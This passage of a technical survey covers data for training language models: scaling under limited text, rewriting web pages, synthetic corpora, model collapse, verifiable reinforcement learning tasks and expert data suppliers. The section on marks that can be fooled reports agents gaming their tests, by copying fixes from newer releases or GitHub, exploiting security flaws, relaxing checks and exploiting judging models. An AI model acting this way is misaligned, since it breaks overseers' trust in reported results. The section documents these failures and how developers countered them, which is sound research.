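U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and P is a fitted constant. The first three terms treat repeated tokens as fresh. The last term is the penalty for repetition, which doubles if the model's size doubles and halves if the unique text doubles with the same number of passes. In a more accurate version with four fitted constants, each extra pass adds more to the penalty than the one before.

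The researchers then trained the models that each formula gives as the best use of 500 million tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

| Formula | With 10^19 FLOP | Perplexity | With 2 × 10^19 FLOP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 390 million parameters, 8 epochs | 18.95 | 700 million, 10 epochs | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million, 6 epochs | 18.65 | 950 million, 7 epochs | 19.34 |
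| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million, 5 epochs | 18.48 | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs | 17.73 |

With either of the older formulas, doubling the compute produced a worse model. The new formula favours larger models and fewer passes over the data, the opposite of what Muennighoff and colleagues advised. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the conflict to a choice in the earlier analysis. However, Muennighoff's team had also tested its advice directly on 25 billion tokens, and the smaller model with more passes performed better. The best balance between model size and number of passes is still uncertain for much larger datasets. It also depends on regularisation, since raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty constant by about 70%.

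Hiding part of the input is another way to discourage memorising, because the model cannot rely on remembering an exact passage. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next token twice, once from the normal text and once from a copy with randomly chosen tokens blanked out. Adding this to strong weight decay helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. They also found that larger models benefit more from additional text, whereas in the Chinchilla formula the benefit is the same for every model size.

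All these experiments repeated the entire dataset. Developers more often repeat a small, valuable source alongside plenty of fresh web text, and Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied that case in more than 2,000 training runs at Apple. They mixed scarce German text, for example, with unlimited English. The scarce text could usefully go through training 15 to 20 times, apparently because the steady supply of fresh text kept the model from overfitting. Their formula treats the two sources differently:

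effective data = (1 − h) × D + t × U × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

D is the total number of training tokens, h is the mixture weight of the scarce source, U is its size, and r is the number of passes over it. The constant t sets how much a scarce token is worth relative to an ordinary one, and r₁ sets how fast repetition loses its value. The contribution of the scarce source levels off, unlike that of the fresh text.

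This is encouraging for mathematics, where a long training run might need about twelve passes over Nemotron-CC-Math. But the best number of passes fell as models grew, so a frontier model might tolerate fewer. Sedova and colleagues also found that broadening the filter can work better than heavy repetition. After 30 billion training tokens, models trained repeatedly on the top 1% of pages had a loss of 2.80 on high-quality text, while those trained on pages from the next 9% had a loss of 2.33.

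| Study | Unique tokens in the scarce data | Parameters | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million to 1.6 billion | 150 million to 1.4 billion | Equivalent to 2.3 times the text, or 5.2 times with groups of models |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 50 million to 6 billion | 15 million to 1 billion | Strong weight decay removes about 70% of the overfitting penalty |
| Xu and colleagues | 100 million to 400 million | 72 million to 1.4 billion | Hidden tokens are worth 1.3 times the text |
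| Sedova and colleagues | 10 million to 2.5 billion | 101 million to 805 million | 15 to 20 passes if the rest of the text is fresh |

The largest dataset in the table is about one five-thousandth the size of the text used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Kim and colleagues expect their savings to hold at any scale because the curves for their three methods have nearly the same shape, but they fitted each curve to only four dataset sizes.

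### How a model rewrites a web page

*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) made rewriting practical for pretraining. Earlier projects had used a large model such as GPT-3.5 to write textbooks from memory, which was expensive and limited the text to what that model knew. Maini and colleagues used a much smaller model, Mistral-7B, to rewrite existing web pages.

1. They took pages from C4 and cut them into passages of at most 300 tokens, because the model tended to drop information from longer ones.
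2. They told the model to paraphrase each passage in one of four styles: simple enough for a toddler, clear prose like Wikipedia's, terse and difficult prose, or questions and answers.
3. They trained new models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text.

The rewritten text had few typing errors, odd symbols or scraps of page layout, so models trained on it alone were worse at predicting ordinary web text. The training mixture therefore included the original text too. With this mixture, a model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 49.4% on eight general tests, compared with 47.3% for one trained on twice as much original text. Training on the mixture reached the same quality as training on the original text alone with about a third of the compute. However, generating 85 billion tokens of rewritten text took about 25,000 hours of GPU time, four times as much as training the model. The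 method saves compute overall when a developer trains a larger model or uses the rewritten text more than once.

Nvidia applied the idea to the whole of Common Crawl. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, wanted more text than strict filters leave. They estimated that only about 1 trillion of DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens are distinct, so a long training run would repeat them many times. They sorted pages by quality, then had a model with 12 billion parameters rewrite the worst pages more cleanly in the style of Wikipedia and write several new versions of each of the best pages.

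| Source pages | What the model wrote | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality (403 billion tokens) | Prose like Wikipedia's | 336 billion |
| High quality (451 billion tokens) | Varied questions with answers | 500 billion |
| | Prose like Wikipedia's | 373 billion |
| | The page's facts, without the padding | 304 billion |
| | A list of key points | 203 billion |
| | A short, clear summary | 158 billion |

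For instance, the model turned a page about dental care into multiple-choice questions, including one on what flossing prevents and another on whether flossing still matters for someone who brushes twice a day. The model generated about 3.4 tokens of rewritten text for each token of high-quality text. The finished corpus has 4.4 trillion tokens of original text and 1.9 trillion of rewritten text.

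Su and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, a little under half of them from this corpus. It scored 70.3% on MMLU, against 65.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which had the same number of parameters and training tokens. Rewriting, better filters and better text extraction all contributed to the gain.

By 2025, the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 had all reported using or benefiting from rewritten text, according to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper by the data-curation company DatologyAI.

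### When rewriting beats repeating

DatologyAI compared several ways to train on 20 billion tokens when only 10 billion tokens of good web text were available. The models had 1 billion parameters, and the scores are averages over 14 tests. The source text differed slightly between experiments.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens, repeated once | 45.5% |
| 20 billion different tokens (for comparison) | 46.2% |
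| 10 billion tokens, plus a model's continuations of them | 46.2% |
| 10 billion tokens, plus summaries of them | 46.7% |
| 10 billion tokens, plus rewritten low-quality pages | 48.6% |
| 10 billion tokens, plus rewritten versions of the same text | 49.2% |
| DatologyAI's full method | 50.4% |

Having a model continue a page helped little more than repeating existing text. Rewriting pages helped much more, and rewriting the good pages a second time was more useful than cleaning up bad ones. A rewriting model with 3 billion parameters was nearly as good as one with 8 billion. DatologyAI sells this kind of data preparation, so its figures for its own method need independent confirmation. Researchers at Meta did, however, reach similar conclusions about rewriting in general.

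Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Models trained on a mix of one-third rewritten and two-thirds original text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on original text alone. Models trained only on rewritten text were no faster. The best share of rewritten text was about 30%, and larger models benefited less from going above that. Like Maini and colleagues, the Meta team compared rewriting with lightly filtered web text, which leaves a lot of room for improvement, so a developer whose text is already good is unlikely to see speed-ups this large.

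Neither team subtracted the cost of rewriting or ruled out a simpler explanation, that the new model was just learning from a more capable one. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, did both. Their formula for the loss is:

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E(R) + P × (1 − R)^s × max((1 − R) × D/T − 1, 0)

In this formula, R is the share of training tokens that a model has rewritten, and T is the amount of original text available. E is no longer constant, because a corpus with more rewritten text is less like ordinary text, but a model may learn some things better from it. The last term, a penalty for repetition, is zero until the model has trained on all the original text once, which happens later when the share of rewritten text is higher.

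The total compute is 6ND for training plus 4 × M × R × D for rewriting, where M is the number of parameters in the rewriting model. Half of the rewriting compute is used to read the original text and half to write the new version. If the rewriting model is the same size as the model being trained, a rewritten token takes 10N operations to produce and train on, compared with 6N for a repeated token.

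With plenty of original text and an existing model to do the rewriting, the best share rose from under 10% for the smallest runs to a predicted 32% at 10^22 FLOP. The researchers fitted the formula to runs with at most 3% of that compute, then trained a 22-billion-parameter model with the predicted share. Its loss was within 1.1% of the forecast.

Their second experiment is more relevant to a leading developer, which has no stronger model to learn from. The team trained a model on one pass over 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, then had that model rewrite them. To follow the rewriting instructions, the model needed 1,000 example documents rewritten by a stronger model. The team then trained new models, each the same size as the one that did the rewriting, on data with various shares of rewritten text. The sizes tested ranged from 550 million to 3 billion parameters.

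Models trained only on original text began to get worse after about three passes. At every model size, the best model trained with some rewritten text was better than any trained on original text alone. For the 3-billion-parameter models, the best share of rewritten text was 13% when the compute budget was enough for three passes over the text and 71% when it was enough for 24. Rewriting gave better results than repetition in mathematics and code at every budget, but on general question-answering tests, repetition was better up to a budget of six passes.

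So a developer can improve a model by rewriting its training text even if the rewriting model contains almost no information beyond that text. The gain was smaller when Roberts and colleagues started from DCLM instead of FineWeb-Edu, which they take as a sign that good original text benefits less from rewriting. Five billion tokens is also a tiny corpus by current standards.

### Text written from scratch

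A model can also write new text from a topic or a few keywords, without a source page. Microsoft's Phi models, from 2023, were small but scored well after training mostly on textbooks written by larger models. Later Phi models again included selected web pages.

In Kang and colleagues' experiments, textbook-style text alone was clearly worse than ordinary web text. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two thirds never did. DatologyAI found that Cosmopedia, a public collection of model-written textbooks, blog posts and stories, improved scores by about as much as plain summaries of web pages. A textbook that a model writes from memory may in effect be a summary of its training data, with the added risk of errors in recall.

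Tying each generated passage to a source reduces this risk. The French company Pleias did so for SYNTH, an entirely synthetic corpus described in *It's All Training* (2026). Pleias began with 58,698 Wikipedia articles, or about 80 million tokens. For each section, one model wrote many questions, varying their type, their difficulty and the kind of person asking. Another wrote the reasoning and an answer based on the section and a related passage. A fifth of the questions had no good answer, so that models trained on them would learn to decline or correct the user. The result was almost 80 billion tokens, about a thousand times as many as in the source articles.

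A model with 600 million parameters trained on SYNTH came within 4.7 percentage points of Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen3 model on 22 multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on eight tests with open answers, despite training on far fewer tokens. It also beat an otherwise identical model trained on Wikipedia itself by 16 to 17 points on the multiple-choice tests, although the Wikipedia model had much less practice at answering questions. The SYNTH model did poorly on tests that require broad knowledge of the kind found across the web, which SYNTH's 58,698 source articles do not contain.

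### Model collapse

In 2023, several groups of researchers warned that training on model-written text could ruin later models. The best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature.

1. A model learns from a limited sample of human text. Some rare facts and phrases are missing by chance. If something should appear once on average in a sample of that size, the chance that it does not appear at all is about 37%.
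2. The model writes a new set of text. It rarely or never produces what was missing, and it adds a few errors of its own.
3. A second model learns only from this new text. It has no way of finding out what the first model left out.
4. The second model writes the text for a third, and so on. Each round loses more of what is rare, until the text is repetitive and bears little resemblance to the original.

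A simple calculation shows how fast this can happen. Suppose each generation estimates the mean and variance of some quantity from 100 samples, then draws 100 new samples from its own estimate. With the most basic estimate of variance, the variance shrinks by an average of 1% per generation, so after 100 generations an average of 37% is left.

Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect with OPT-125m, a small Meta model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each new generation on text produced by the previous one. Given the start of a passage about medieval church building, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round's training data, the models got only slightly worse.

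Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that the collapse comes from throwing away the old text in each round. They trained a series of models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, starting with a collection of children's stories. When each new set of stories replaced the last, the loss rose with every round. When they added each new set to all the earlier ones, it stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" text in this experiment was synthetic.)

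They also proved the difference for a much simpler kind of model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If c is the error of the first model, the error after n rounds is:

- Replacing the data: c × n
- Replacing it with a larger synthetic set each time: c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)
- Adding to it: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After 100 rounds, these come to 100c, 5.2c and 1.6c. The last sum never exceeds 1.65c, however many rounds follow, because each new set is a smaller part of the total than the one before, so its errors matter less. A larger synthetic set slows the damage but cannot stop it without the original data. The protection was weaker for images, where the error still rose slowly even when the researchers kept all the data.

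Adding generated text to the original data is much closer to what developers do than replacing that data. Nemotron-CC has more than twice as much original text as rewritten text, and OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists Common Crawl and human-written material alongside text from earlier GPT models. Old crawls also remain available, so no developer has to train on model-written text alone. Kim and colleagues found that a model could improve by learning from its own output, as long as the original tokens stayed in the mixture.

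Gerstgrasser and colleagues' models trained on everything ever collected, but a real training run has a fixed budget and could give human text a shrinking share of it. Archives from before chatbots also don't cover anything that happened after 2022. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse after one round of training with rewritten text, but some mixtures with generated textbooks followed the pattern that the theory predicts. However, developers filter model-written text, and neither collapse experiment included that step.

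### AI-written pages on the web

Developers collect AI-written web pages unintentionally, in addition to the synthetic text they generate themselves. *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), a study by the marketing company Graphite, used a detector to classify 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl. It classed about half of the articles published since late 2024 as mostly AI-written, up from very few before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The share had stopped rising quickly by mid-2024. These figures depend on the detector's accuracy, and it cannot reliably identify AI-written text that a person has edited. They also cover only articles, many of which companies publish to attract search traffic, so the share for the whole web is probably different.

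So far, there is little sign that generated text on the web has harmed models. In 2024, the FineWeb team trained separate small models on each of its crawls. Models trained on the latest crawls did at least as well as those trained on older ones, even though phrases that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "as a large language model", had become much more common. The comparison ended with crawls from early 2024 and relied on tests that reward clear explanations, which chatbots are good at writing. A loss of rare knowledge or stylistic variety might not show up in the results.

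Filters may not help much, because a fluent AI-written article can look like good educational text. Some researchers avoid the problem by using older pages, as Roberts and colleagues did when they kept only text that Common Crawl collected before 2023. A developer can do the same for an experiment, but a commercial model also has to cover recent events.

### What rewriting can and cannot add

Maini and colleagues concluded that rewritten text cannot give a model new knowledge and only helps it learn faster. Most of their results fit this. On five tests of specialised subjects, their model scored 45.5%, about the same as a model trained on ten times as much web text and code. But on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, training only on rewritten text raised the score from 34.1% to 44.0%. The researchers suspect that the rewriting model corrected mistakes in the web pages using knowledge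 it had learned elsewhere, and that the new model learned these corrections.

Roberts and colleagues found a larger transfer of skill. At 10^22 FLOP, replacing all the original web text with rewritten versions lowered the loss on mathematics from 1.33 to 0.80 bits per byte, and on code from 1.04 to 0.53. The original text contained little mathematics or code, but SmolLM2, the model that rewrote it, had trained on large collections of both, and some of what it had learned ended up in the rewritten pages.

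However, a model trained on rewritten text can outperform the model that rewrote it. The 22-billion-parameter model predicted text from 10 of 16 sources better than SmolLM2 did, with about a tenth of the training compute. It was worse at code, for which SmolLM2 had better data.

Rewriting can make a badly written page clear, put the same fact in several forms so that a model remembers it, and pass on what another model has learned. It cannot recover facts that nobody recorded. If a source omits a detail, the rewriting model must either omit it or invent something plausible, and the training text will not show which it did. Generated text can add something new when there is an independent way to check it, such as running a program against its tests.

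## From 2024: Tasks with checkable answers and work by paid experts

If a program can check answers, a model can produce useful training data for itself. The developer supplies a task and a way to check the answer, the model attempts the task many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first well-known model to rely heavily on this kind of reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek published the first detailed account in January 2025. Developers have since built tens of thousands of tasks and paid professionals to write more. Unlike the stock of human text, the supply of tasks is not fixed, because developers can always make new ones. But good tasks are expensive, and a lot of valuable work can't be checked both cheaply and reliably.

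### How marked attempts become training data

Mathematics problems with a definite answer are the simplest case. One example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) takes n positive numbers, a₁ to aₙ, that add up to 17, and defines S as the smallest possible value of:

√(1² + a₁²) + √(3² + a₂²) + … + √((2n − 1)² + aₙ²)

The task is to find the only value of n for which S is a whole number. Each term is the length of a sloping line that rises by an odd number and runs across by one of the a's. Laid end to end, the lines rise by n² and run across by 17. Their total length is smallest when they form one straight line, so S = √(n⁴ + 289), which is a whole number only when n = 12. The marking program checks only that the final answer is 12.

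Code is checked by running it against a set of tests. In another example, the task is to write a program that counts certain substrings (unbroken runs of letters) in a word. Each letter in the substring must occur exactly k times, and neighbouring letters must be at most two places apart in the alphabet. For "igigee" with k = 2, the answer is 3, because "igig", "ee" and the whole word qualify. DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs, including words of up to 100,000 letters. A word that long has 5 billion substrings, so a solution that examines them one by one runs out of time. The team discarded tests that known correct solutions failed and kept those that caught known wrong solutions.

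The model makes 16 attempts at each task. An attempt earns a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the training method compares it with the other attempts at the same task:

A = (r − m)/s

Here m is the average of the 16 rewards and s is their standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If four attempts succeed, A is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If only one succeeds, its A is 3.87, so training reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the task.

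A task is therefore useful only while the model sometimes solves it. A model that solves a task 1% of the time has an 85% chance of failing all 16 attempts. Once a model solves a task every time, it needs harder tasks to keep improving.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek built its R1 models on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The team first trained the base model by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked solutions, and called the result R1-Zero. A program could grade every reasoning task used for the R1 models.

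| Task | Number | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Final answer |
| Competition programming | 17,000 | Hidden tests |
| Bug fixes from GitHub issues | 8,000 | The project's tests |
| Chemistry, biology, physics and other science | 22,000 | Multiple choice |
| Logic puzzles | 15,000 | Final answer |

(The paper's own table gives 17,000 coding tasks in all, while its text adds the bug fixes on top, so the total is either 80,000 or 88,000.)

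During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The solutions grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its work or tried another approach. Nobody had given it examples of this during reinforcement learning. However, its pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so these habits may not have been entirely new.

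R1-Zero's training run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of 5.3 million attempts. A set of 80,000 questions would have been repeated about four times, but the paper reports 1.6 passes, so R1-Zero may have had more questions than the list shows.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, and then collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other work, fine-tuned on the whole set of about 4.3 billion tokens, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, only slightly higher than R1-Zero, but on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it scored 65.9% to R1-Zero's 50.0%.

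R1 improved much less at fixing real software. Tests on whole projects took so long to run that DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning for this work at scale.

### Turning repositories into tasks

By January 2026, Xiaomi had 90,000 coding tasks with real software environments, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Merged pull requests are a good source for such tasks because each comes with a problem, a solution and often tests. Two later reports, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), explain how developers convert pull requests into tasks, mostly with AI agents.

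1. An agent checks that the project builds and runs in a container, an isolated environment that a computer can copy and reset. It then restores the project to its state before the change.
2. The linked issue becomes the task description. If there is no clear issue, a model writes one from the change, leaving out anything that would reveal the solution.
3. The tests must separate the old code from the new. Some must fail before the change and pass after it, and others must pass both times to show that nothing else broke. Xiaomi runs them eight times and rejects tasks with unstable results.
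4. The developer removes later versions of the code, build files and anything else that might contain the answer, and restricts network access.
5. Several agents attempt the task, and another compares their solutions with the marks. A good solution that fails suggests that the tests are too strict, and a bad one that passes suggests that they miss something.
6. DeepSeek then has a repair agent fix any faults, and the task goes through the checks again.

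Ninety thousand tasks is less than 0.02% of the 500 million pull requests that GitHub projects merge each year. Most of those pull requests are too trivial, too hard to run or too poorly tested to be much use, but the supply is far from exhausted. The work lies in making each task run and grade answers correctly.

DeepSeek credits essentially all of its latest post-training gains to larger, more varied and more checkable sets of tasks. This is plausible because the team deliberately introduced no new training algorithms, but it also started from a new base model, which could explain some of the gains.

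### The scale of training in 2026

Xiaomi published unusually complete figures for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model with 42 billion active parameters. The totals in the last two rows are calculated, assuming for MiMo that the run lasted the 30 steps shown in Xiaomi's chart.

| | R1-Zero | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per step | 32 | 1,568 |
| Attempts per task | 16 | 16 |
| Tokens per attempt | At most 32,768, later 65,536 | 110,000 to 150,000 on average |
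| Steps | 10,400 | 30 |
| Tasks drawn, with repeats | 333,000 | 47,000 |
| Attempts | 5.3 million | 750,000 |

Attempts have become much longer because the model now works as an agent, reading files, running commands and correcting its mistakes. About 68% of MiMo's tasks were coding, 13% visual design and 12% general use of software tools, and the rest involved cybersecurity and following long instructions. MiMo's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. It also rose from about 50% to 66% when the model worked through three agent programs it had not used in training.

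Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for this model and $0.9 million for a smaller one. For the larger model, generating attempts accounted for 44% of that cost, updating the model for 44% and grading the attempts for 13%. Its pretraining on 30 trillion tokens took about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula. At an assumed $1.5 million per 10^24 FLOP, pretraining would have cost about $11 million, so reinforcement learning cost a little under a quarter as much.

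The shares are very different when measured in tokens. Thirty steps produced roughly 100 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the pretraining total. These tokens are expensive to generate but require very little outside text, since 16 attempts at a single task yield about 2 million tokens. Because a token count alone would hide a shortage of different tasks, *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures such data by the number of tasks, the number of environments, and the number of attempts at each combination.

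Hosting the attempts also takes a lot of computing power. DeepSeek ran millions of isolated environments at once while training V4.1-Flash, with more than 2,500 on each machine.

American developers publish much less. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. If so, OpenAI made those gains without a new pretraining corpus.

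### Paid experts and simulated workplaces

Office work rarely comes with tests, so someone has to write the task and decide what a good result looks like. Developers pay experts for three main kinds of work: writing solutions for a model to imitate, writing rubrics that list what an answer must contain, and helping to build simulated workplaces where an agent can practise.

Xiaomi has built simulated workplaces in which a model's work can be checked, with AI agents doing most of the building. Each workplace contains documents, databases and local imitations of office software that respond like the real programs. The agents make names, dates and totals agree across the files, so a task can require comparing several of them. A rubric divides the grading into yes-or-no items. Ordinary code checks items such as a database value or a file format, and a language model judges the more open-ended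 ones. The workplace resets after each attempt.

Rubrics also extend reinforcement learning to long written answers. In the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), an agent searches for sources and writes a research report, a judging model scores the report against a rubric, and the scores are used as rewards.

The best-documented supplier is Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and researchers. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026).

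Surge, another large supplier, had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025), which also describes Mercor's simulated software for reviewing patient records and legal contracts. 姚 (2026) reports in *大模型竞争进入下半场* that Snorkel AI reached a valuation of more than $3.5 billion in 2026 after its revenue grew 18-fold. Snorkel tries to get more out of experts' time by having them write rules that software applies to many records. For one cancer-screening model, clinical specialists wrote eight rules and checked them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand.

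Spending on environments is harder to establish. Shafaq News, citing a 2025 TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Whether the company spent the money is not public. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds environments, in July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

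Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its experts, or roughly $410 million in those six months. At an assumed $100 an hour, that buys about 4 million hours of work. If the experts spent all those hours writing, at an assumed 500 words an hour, they would produce 2.6 billion tokens. Each token would cost 16 cents, four times the per-token cost of HarperCollins's licence. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion tokens, more than 17,000 times as many. Expert writing cannot replace web text at these prices. Writing a task or a rubric is a better use of an expert's time because a model can practise on it repeatedly.

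Mercor is seeking customers beyond the largest AI companies. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that ordinary companies can now post-train open models on their own work. The company also plans an Asian office and hopes to sell to Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

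### Marks that can be fooled, and work without a cheap check

Training reinforces any behavior that earns a high mark, including cheating. Xiaomi describes an agent that was given the task of fixing a bug in pytest, a testing tool. It installed a newer release that already contained the fix and read the answer from the source code. Other agents copied fixes from GitHub or looked them up in the discussion of the original bug. DeepSeek's agents exploited recently disclosed security flaws and found answers in a service that supplies software packages.

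Before training, Xiaomi had an agent look for such loopholes, closed those it found, and repeated the process until the agent found no more. Confirmed cheating then stayed below 2% of attempts, though this counts only the cheating that monitors caught. Even when they didn't cheat, models that Xiaomi trained on test results alone increasingly wrote code that hid errors or relaxed checks to pass. Adding a grader that compared the quality of passing solutions led to smaller, cleaner code changes.

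Judging models are easier to exploit than tests. DeepSeek avoided judging models for R1's reasoning tasks. It used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second round, because longer training with them taught the model to exploit the judging model. Rubrics with narrow yes-or-no items are harder to exploit, but someone still has to write the right items.

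DeepSeek also left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to mark them. Software can now check proofs written in a formal language, so that gap has narrowed. The quality of writing, legal strategy and management advice is still a matter of judgement, and testing some scientific claims requires a laboratory.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives a rough idea of how uneven the coverage is. It matched 29 public benchmarks of agents to official lists of American jobs and found that they covered 924 of 18,797 work tasks, or 5%. The benchmarks covered 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor sells the kinds of tasks that are missing, so it has an interest in the result, and developers' private collections are probably broader.

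### Whether this training adds new ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. If it only improves reliability, pretraining data still limits which problems a model can solve, and a shortage of good text matters more.

The best-known evidence for a ceiling comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models' pass@k scores (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them on every mathematics test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about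 9 points at 128 attempts.

This can happen because training narrows the range of approaches a model tries. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training steers it away from the approach that works, that chance may fall to zero, even as its average score rises.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read the successful solutions to the hardest school-level problems each model solved, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 problems from the original model and 23 of 25 from the trained model. The original models also gave a reasonable probability to the solutions the trained models wrote. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions did let a smaller model solve new problems.

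The models in these experiments were small, however, and most of the training used well-known problem sets. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) examines the question under tighter control, using synthetic reasoning problems so that the researchers knew exactly what each model had seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning did raise pass@128, but only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the tasks were just beyond what the model could reliably do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a curriculum, with tasks ordered so that the model can build on earlier ones, can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

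A calculation shows why the order of tasks could matter. Suppose a problem needs five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would solve the problem once in 100,000 attempts, so even 1,024 attempts would succeed only about 1% of the time. If training on easier tasks first raised each step to 90%, the model would solve the problem 59% of the time. This would count as a new ability under the pass@k measure, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

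Recent large runs are consistent with this but do not prove it. Xiaomi found that training on coding tasks also improved mathematics and general reasoning, and its DeepSWE scores rose steadily. Those scores average three attempts per task, so they do not show what the earlier model could have done with hundreds of attempts.

Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong marks is less suited to teaching new facts than new combinations of steps, because each mark carries at most one bit of information. All 5.3 million marks in R1-Zero's run held less than 0.7 megabytes. That is enough to change how a model uses what it knows, but far too little to replace what it learns from trillions of tokens of text. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* suggests that environments may eventually serve mainly to generate solutions for ordinary fine-tuning, as R1's did for smaller models. A model would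 then need to discover a skill through reinforcement learning only once, and later models could learn it from the recorded solutions.

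## From 2025: New data from laboratories and national programmes

Only an experiment can show whether a new alloy cracks when heated, whereas a program can check a proof. Papers describe some of these experiments but omit most of the failures. Since 2025, several companies have therefore built automated laboratories, partly to produce their own training data, and governments have begun to pool the measurements that public research already generates. This data has clearly improved specialised models, but there is little public evidence that it improves general language models beyond the tasks measured. Laboratories also return results thousands of times more slowly than programs that mark answers.

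### How an automated laboratory produces data

A paper might state that a powder has a certain crystal structure, based on an X-ray diffraction pattern, which is a long list of angles and the strength of the scattered X-rays at each. The pattern also shows impurities and unreacted material that the paper may never mention.

Laboratories that collect such data for AI mostly follow the same cycle:

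1. A model proposes an experiment, using published work, simulations and earlier results.
2. Robots carry it out, for example by mixing powders and heating them.
3. Instruments measure the product, and software or a model interprets the measurements.
4. The laboratory stores the aim, the procedure and the result together, whether or not the experiment worked.
5. The model uses the record to choose the next experiment, and developers may later train on it.

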